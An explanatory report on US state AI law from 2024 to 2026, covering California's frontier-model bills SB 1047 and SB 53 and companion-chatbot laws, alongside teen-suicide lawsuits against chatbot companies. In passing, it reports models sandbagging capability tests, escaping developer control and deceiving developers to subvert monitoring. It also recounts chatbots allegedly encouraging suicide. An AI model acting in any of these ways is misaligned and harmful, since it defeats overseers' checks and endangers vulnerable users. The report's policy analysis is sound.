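# US state AI laws on catastrophic risk and on companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026

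## Two kinds of AI harm and the tools states have to regulate them

Since 2024, US state legislatures have written two kinds of law on AI safety. Frontier safety-plan laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and, usually, protect employees who raise concerns. Companion-chatbot laws apply to companies that offer conversational AI systems able to serve as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, and they govern how those systems interact with users, especially children. In the autumn of 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) for frontier models and SB 243 for companion chatbots.

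Two hypothetical cases show how different the problems are. Suppose a man with little laboratory training asks an AI model to help him make a biological weapon. The model explains technical material in terms he can follow and helps him find out why an experiment failed. If he succeeds, one attack may kill hundreds of people who never used the model.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot every night for several months. The chatbot stores what she tells it and answers warmly. She sees less of her friends. When she starts to write about hurting herself, the replies are sympathetic at first, but after some weeks they encourage self-harm.

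Most of the evidence that AI could help someone build a weapon comes from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research up to December 2025 by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. It is less clear how much a model adds to what a determined person could find online. Early trials found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. An attacker would still need to obtain materials and equipment.

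Evidence of harm from companion chatbots comes from ordinary use. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. They also cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Most users come to no obvious harm, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the apps' users in the tens of millions and reports signs of growing loneliness and social withdrawal in a small share of them, which is still a large number of people.

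### How the harms differ

The weapon attack is one rare event with many victims, and frontier laws define their subject accordingly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, contains the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

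- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The girl's case falls outside this definition, and so would a thousand such deaths over five years, because each would be a separate incident with one victim.

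*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misuse from unintended harm in a table of harmful uses. It classes planning a biological attack as misuse, where the victims are people other than the user. When someone relies on an empathetic chatbot and so puts off seeing a professional, the harm is unintended and the victim is the user.

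When nobody intends the harm, we have to look for its causes in the product and the business behind it. Rauh and colleagues followed a fixed script through five popular companion apps, before and after paying for a subscription, and recorded how the interfaces behaved. Every app had "dark patterns", meaning interface features that benefit the designer at the user's expense. A user who closed a chat in HiWaifu got a prompt to talk to similar characters. Replika's "diary" feature strengthened the illusion that the character stayed active while the app was shut. The study measured design, not its effects on anyone's health. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that the underlying causes are commercial incentives, short product cycles and systems that companies tune to maximise engagement, but they leave these links for others to test.

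Both harms are hard for outsiders to foresee. A dangerous capability is present in a model before anyone misuses it, so the developer can test for it. But the tests are imperfect (models have deliberately underperformed on them in experiments), and developers sometimes withhold the results because they are sensitive. A companion chatbot's replies may each look benign but do damage when the same pattern repeats over weeks, which Ibrahim and colleagues call "compositional" behaviour. Most safety tests miss it because they examine single replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

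The best record of what happened to the girl is her chat history, and the company holds it. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) note in *CompanionSim* that AI companies publish broad trends from their users' conversations but seldom let outside researchers use the systems that produce those trends. The three researchers simulated 2,240 conversations partly because they lacked real ones.

### Where the idea of "interaction harms" comes from

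Researchers separated the two problems before legislators did. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six groups. It put help with weapons under "malicious uses". A separate group, "human-computer interaction harms", covered the risks that people will trust a system too much because it seems human, and that such a system will open new ways to manipulate them. The paper traced these risks partly to how companies train the models and partly to product design.

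They also marked each risk as observed or anticipated. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from earlier lists of this kind, reproduces a later version in which overreliance on humanlike systems is still labeled "anticipated". That label was out of date by late 2025, after lawsuits against chatbot companies, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing.

A second source is the study of how people use computers, which included work on dark patterns well before chatbots. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, say that work treats harm narrowly, as the direct effect of an interface on the individual using it. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues combined this work with "interactional ethics", which judges an AI system by how it treats a person over a relationship. They use "interaction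 harms" to mean problems that develop through repeated use, such as one-sided attachment, manipulation and overreliance.

State chatbot laws cover a somewhat wider category, interaction-level harm, which includes any harm that arises from conversations between a person and a chatbot. A single sexual message to a child counts, as does dependence that develops over months. The difference matters in drafting because a legislature can prohibit a type of message much more easily than it can prohibit gradual dependence.

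### Models, products and the compute threshold

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. GPT-5 is a foundation model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several OpenAI models with a chat interface, web access, content filters and other software. A company can also build a chatbot on a model that another company trained, by paying to connect its own software to that model.

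So the law can apply to developers, which train models, and to operators, which make chatbots available to users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines "operator" in roughly this way, and a company can be one whether or not it trained a model. OpenAI is a developer and, where ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, also an operator. A small company whose companion app runs on another company's model is only an operator.

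For weapons risks, it makes most sense to regulate the model, because dangerous knowledge in a model is potentially available through every product built on it, and the developer is best placed to test for it. For harm to companion chatbot users, the product matters more, because the operator decides on the character's personality, the notifications, the age checks and what happens when a user mentions suicide. But filters that block questions about weapons are often part of the product, and a model's training affects how readily it flatters a distressed user. Knox and colleagues point out that people turn to ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support as well as to products sold as companions.

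Frontier laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations in total. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. California counts computation from later rounds of training as well as the original run. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

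The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The paper also reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That count may well be too low, because companies disclose little about how they train their models.

Training computation is a stand-in for capability, and its main advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts. It may become a less reliable measure over time, because developers now get much of their improvement by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of the definition, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

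The threshold is almost useless as a guide to interaction-level harm, because people evidently don't need a frontier model to become attached to a chatbot. Replika gained half a million downloads in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### The legal tools

Disclosure is the mildest of these tools. A frontier developer may have to publish a safety plan explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model. A chatbot operator may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. In *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year, nearly all of which included such a notice. Some bills required it at the start of a conversation or every three hours, others as often as every half-hour. Disclosure costs little, but it works only if somebody reads the notice and can act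 on it. Anthis and colleagues cite experiments in which standard disclaimers often had limited effect.

Under a duty to follow its own plan, a company writes and publishes the plan, and the state can penalise the company for departing from it. In California the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and the same law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This arrangement makes sense where engineers know far more than officials about what is dangerous, but a company can write a plan so vague that it is easy to follow.

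When legislators ban features, they decide for themselves what a product may not do. Bills in Hawaii and Oregon, for example, targeted designs that foster dependency, such as rewards for prolonged use. An official can often check compliance by opening the app. But legislators have to guess which features cause harm and then define which chatbots the ban covers. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a definition based on what a system can do may cover tutoring tools. A definition based on how a company markets its product could miss a general assistant that people use as a companion.

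Many chatbot bills also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. The protocol takes effect only after the user has expressed distress. None of the bills the Forum tracked would have required a chatbot to end a risky conversation automatically.

Other tools give the state information it would not otherwise have. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as harm from loss of control of a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incident reports suit rare, distinct events. For chatbots, a yearly count is more practical, such as the number of referrals to crisis lines, though that number can't show whether anyone was helped.

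In an audit, an independent expert checks a company's work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom CSIS quotes, objects to companies that "grade their own homework". Industry has opposed compulsory outside evaluation, and legislators in California and New York removed it from their frontier bills before the final text. Whistleblower protection, which costs less than auditing, forbids companies to punish or silence employees who report danger. Those employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company isn't following its published plan.

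States can enforce these laws through the attorney general or through private lawsuits. An attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue over a missing plan or a false statement before anyone is hurt, but has limited staff and many other laws to enforce. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute. It suits chatbot harms better than catastrophic ones, because the victim is identifiable and has a family and a chat history. SB 53 leaves civil penalties to the attorney general alone, while SB 243 allows private suits. Older law on negligence and defective products may also apply to both kinds of harm, but how well it fits AI is uncertain when a developer, an operator and the user have all contributed to the outcome.

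### Federal limits on state law

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can expressly displace state rules, or courts can find that a state rule obstructs a federal one. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that the White House considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so Congress and the courts pose the larger threat to state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

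The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits states. A law may conflict with it by restricting what a chatbot can tell users or by compelling a company to speak. The Future of Privacy Forum sees possible problems with requirements to repeat notices during conversations and to report on what users say about suicide. A requirement to publish a safety plan also compels speech, though about the company's own practices. Courts generally scrutinize laws based on the content of speech more closely than laws that regulate conduct, so a ban on rewarding long sessions is probably easier to defend than a ban on discussing a topic.

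## California's frontier law, from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53 (2024 to September 2025)

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI models, in February 2024. Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

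### SB 1047 and the veto

According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other harms of similar gravity. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could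 not have released the model.

SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, as negligence law does. A court could therefore have compared a company's safety protocol with its competitors' and found it inadequate, even if the company had followed it fully. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including events that raised the risk of critical harm without hurting anyone. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on audits and thresholds.

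If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), argued that it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the AI industry's global hub.

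In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large system even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

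Under these objections, a law should cover more models, because small ones may be as dangerous as large ones, but fewer uses, because harmless functions should escape regulation. A law aimed at particular risky uses might satisfy both objections, but that approach works poorly for weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so whatever its developer intended.

Although he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence, and sought help from the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

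### What the working group recommended

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It argued that legislators have to decide before good evidence exists, and that they may pass useless or unnecessary rules if they act too early or fail to prevent harm if they wait too long. The group therefore favoured laws that produce evidence.

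Developers hold most of that evidence. The group cited an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The report also drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies misrepresented what they knew about the dangers of their products while governments were deciding what to do. (The group added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.)

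It followed a principle of "trust but verify", recommending that companies publish how they assess and address risks, how they protect their models from theft and how independent their outside testers are. It also recommended that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. It said whistleblower protection might need to cover more than breaches of the law, because a company that violates its own safety policy by releasing a model may not be breaking any law.

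Bommasani and colleagues also described transparency as "often insufficient" without some means of verification. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology on their own. The report therefore called for outside assessment and for legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid them to test for safety flaws.

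The group accepted that any threshold measure would be imperfect, and asked for ways to replace the measure as well as change the cutoff. It warned against thresholds based on a company's size because small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the report appeared. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April version would only have protected whistleblowers and set up a body to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that cannot afford their own. These were two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047.

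After the working group reported, Wiener added requirements to SB 53 for published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits of whether each developer was following its own protocol, according to its analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

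Amendments on September 5 removed the audit requirement. The committee's analysis for a second hearing six days later, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main changes with SB 1047, and its July column includes the committee's own amendments.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
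|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Developer discloses whether it has one | No provision |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Minimum size | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue for the main duties |
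| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the thresholds | State agency | Attorney general | Legislature, on an agency's advice |

Neither analysis gives a specific argument against audits. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties (CalMatters, transcript of the *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, so Wiener had good reason to settle with him before the vote.

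The result only partly follows the working group's advice. The Assembly committee noted that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The revenue threshold goes against the group's advice on company size, which CalChamber and two technology trade associations quoted in their letter opposing the bill unless amended. Wiener answered at the hearing that start-ups shouldn't have the same duties as Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that training a model of this size is very expensive anyway.

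The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it the next day. In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Which developers the law covers

A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. Wiener told the September hearing that the law applies to any company that does business in California, wherever it is based. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which the law defines by their revenue in the previous calendar year.

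Very few companies may meet these definitions because of the compute threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. This count, like Epoch AI's count of models, was probably too low, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which companies must comply.

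SB 53 imposes no duties on a developer below the threshold, however capable its models are. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might become catastrophically dangerous and might then need further legislation. California's Department of Technology advises on the definitions each year but cannot change them, so a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold would stay outside the law until legislators acted.

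### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a safety plan has to address. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so courts may have to decide how likely a disaster must be. Because the definition includes development, it covers accidents inside the company before release.

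The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the only cause. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in a company's share value does not.

The harm must also arise from a "single incident". The July version said "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let a prosecutor add up the victims of a series of connected attacks. The final text lowered the number of victims from 100 to 50 but removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model might pose a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times and still fall outside the definition. The act does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether a week of linked attacks on several hospitals would be one incident or many.

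Wiener knew the bill might not cover harm from chatbots. When a colleague asked him at the September hearing which disasters he had in mind, he named weapons and attacks on banks or the electric grid. He then mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The bill's "single incident" wording seems to exclude such cases.

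Finally, the incident must be of a kind the act lists. Help with a weapon counts only if it is expert-level, though the act sets no test for what qualifies.

A cyberattack, or one of the listed crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft), counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes attacks in which a human directs the model, however much damage they do. This is a large gap for cyberattacks, because a criminal who uses a model as a tool will normally supervise it. The July version of the bill had covered models that assisted in a cyberattack, and crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention.

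The clause on escape from control could cover some damage that the clause on crimes misses, for example if an escaped model disables a power plant by accident.

The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information from a model that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. This last exclusion fits the working group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other older technologies already pose. A developer can use it to argue that its model only repeated what is in a textbook. That argument is weaker if the model found the error in a failed experiment, which a textbook can't do.

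### The safety plan and the transparency report

A large frontier developer's safety plan has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
- reducing the risks it finds;
- reviewing those measures before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company;
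- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the plan;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its own staff follow the plan;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The company must review the plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

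Every frontier developer must publish a separate transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, outside evaluators' role, and any other steps they took under the plan. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

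A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential, although the July version of the bill would have made the assessments public. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and outsiders will know little about the risks during that time.

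Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 has no such clause.

### Incident reports

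The 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the duty applies to frontier developers of any revenue. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
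- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July version of SB 53 counted any theft of model weights as a reportable incident. Under the final text, if a foreign government copied a frontier model, the developer would have to tell the state only if somebody was hurt as a result. Only the clause on deception by a model covers incidents that have not yet caused harm, and it excludes deception during a test the developer designed to provoke it.

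A company must send a warning of imminent danger to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalChamber and its allies objected to the 15-day reporting deadline because a company might not know all the facts by then, but the statute lets a company amend its report later.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. All incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary that names no company. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

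### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their safety plans. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The civil penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to the $1 million limit. The attorney general can seek it when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own plan. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them, so they face no civil penalty under this part of the law for failing to do so.

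CalChamber and its allies called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Enforcement would seriously hurt such a company only if the attorney general could prove many violations or if the lawsuit itself damaged the company's reputation.

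### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the law's rules on plans, reports and statements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report such a danger even if the company is breaking no law. This provision refers to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

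The employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can halt the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

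Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct in any industry. Before 2026, an engineer who revealed that an AI company was ignoring its own safety policy might not have been reporting anything illegal. SB 53 made it illegal for a large frontier developer to depart from its plan, so any employee can now report that under the general law.

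Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously if they have a good-faith belief. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. Protection against retaliation still requires reasonable cause, a higher standard, so an employee who reports an honest suspicion on thin evidence, and whose identity then leaks, may have no claim under SB 53.

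Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the threshold of more than 50 casualties will deter people from coming forward and has no precedent in whistleblower law. An engineer who sees a safeguard fail can seldom calculate how many people might die. She also objects that the protections exclude contractors, consultants and outside auditors. This is a practical weakness, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws. CalChamber and its allies made the opposite complaint, that existing law already protected AI workers and that one industry did not need special rules.

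### Can a company be judged by its own plan?

Supporters preferred transparency to prescription partly because experts still know little about managing these risks. Specific tests written into the statute in 2025 might have been obsolete within a year or two. Under a transparency law, a company can revise its methods as the science improves, provided that it tells the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53 on these grounds and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

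Anthropic also argued in its letter, which the Assembly committee reproduces, that a legal duty on all the companies would reduce the temptation to compete by cutting back on testing and disclosure. Several leading companies already published safety policies voluntarily, but Anthropic said that cutting back might give a company an advantage as models grew more powerful. Billen similarly argued that the law would for the first time hold companies to promises they had already made.

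Under SB 53, each company writes the plan by which the state will judge it. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend at least four weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". Both have described their approach to outside assessment, but the attorney general could easily enforce only the first promise. The law therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. SB 1047 would have required a protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, but SB 53 does not repeat that requirement. A company can also weaken its plan at any time without official approval, as long as it publishes a justification.

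Bommasani and colleagues called this danger "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that changes nothing. They answered that journalists, researchers and governments could use public information to press for improvement. That is plausible for safety plans, since a weak plan will look bad beside a competitor's stronger one. Their argument would be more convincing if auditors also checked what the companies wrote.

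Without audits, the state depends on whistleblowers and the ban on false statements to catch a company that ignores its plan or lies about it. Neither helps when a company follows a poor plan. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the act imposes no general duty of care. Anyone harmed by a company that followed an inadequate plan would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

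## Chatbot deaths, lawsuits and the first companion-chatbot laws (2024 to October 2025)

When California passed SB 53, no AI model had yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the law describes. In the same months, legislators debated companion-chatbot bills in response to deaths that had already happened. The mother of one of the children who died testified for one of these bills, SB 243, at several hearings. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064.

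### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to AI characters. He named his character after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and developed a romantic and sexual relationship with it. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024.

The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), a staff analysis of AB 1064, reproduces some of Setzer's messages, as published in *The New York Times*. When he wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself, the character answered, in role, that it would not let him hurt himself. On the night he died, he asked what it would say if he could come home right away, and it urged him to. Software that scans single messages for talk of self-harm would probably have caught the earlier message but missed this last exchange, which doesn't mention suicide.

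His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleges that the company used addictive design and sexual content to draw her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him detailed information about methods and helped him draft a note. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, so a law limited to products marketed that way would not have covered it.

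Surviving messages show that both boys discussed suicide with a chatbot before their deaths. It is much harder to establish that a chatbot caused either death, or that a company was legally at fault. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes, for example, that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. The findings of AB 1064, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), blur this distinction. They describe what "allegedly" happened to the two boys, then state as fact that such harms are "the direct result of design choices", although no court had decided that.

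Both bills were already before the legislature when Raine's parents sued, but the case gave them new urgency. State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced SB 243, wrote to every California legislator about it. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1064, said the outcry over such cases had helped her bill win votes from both parties. The companies also responded in September 2025, when OpenAI announced parental controls and Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers.

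### The settlements and the lawsuits that followed

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google before her case reached a verdict, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that the settlements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

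Cynthia Montoya and her family, from Colorado, also settled. Her daughter Juliana died by suicide at 13 in November 2023, before Setzer's death. Police found chats on her phone in which Character.AI characters introduced sexual content she had not asked for, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). A settlement gives a family some redress, but it does not establish whether the company was at fault, and later plaintiffs cannot rely on it as a precedent.

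By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits in state and federal courts over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. Some concern adults, such as Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old whose family sued Google. The Raine case was still pending. The count measures how often people blame a chatbot for serious harm, which may differ greatly from how often a chatbot causes it. Some families will sue without good evidence, and others will not sue because they never see the chat history or do not want a lawsuit.

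The number has risen since. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. By December 1, families and other plaintiffs had 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

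These cases show that people can sue chatbot companies without a companion-chatbot law. But lawsuits come after the harm, take years and often end in private settlements. Legislators in New York and California wanted rules that would apply before anyone was hurt.

### New York's companion law

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first of these laws in May 2025, as part of the state budget, and it took effect on November 5. (Padilla's office later described SB 243 as the first in the nation.)

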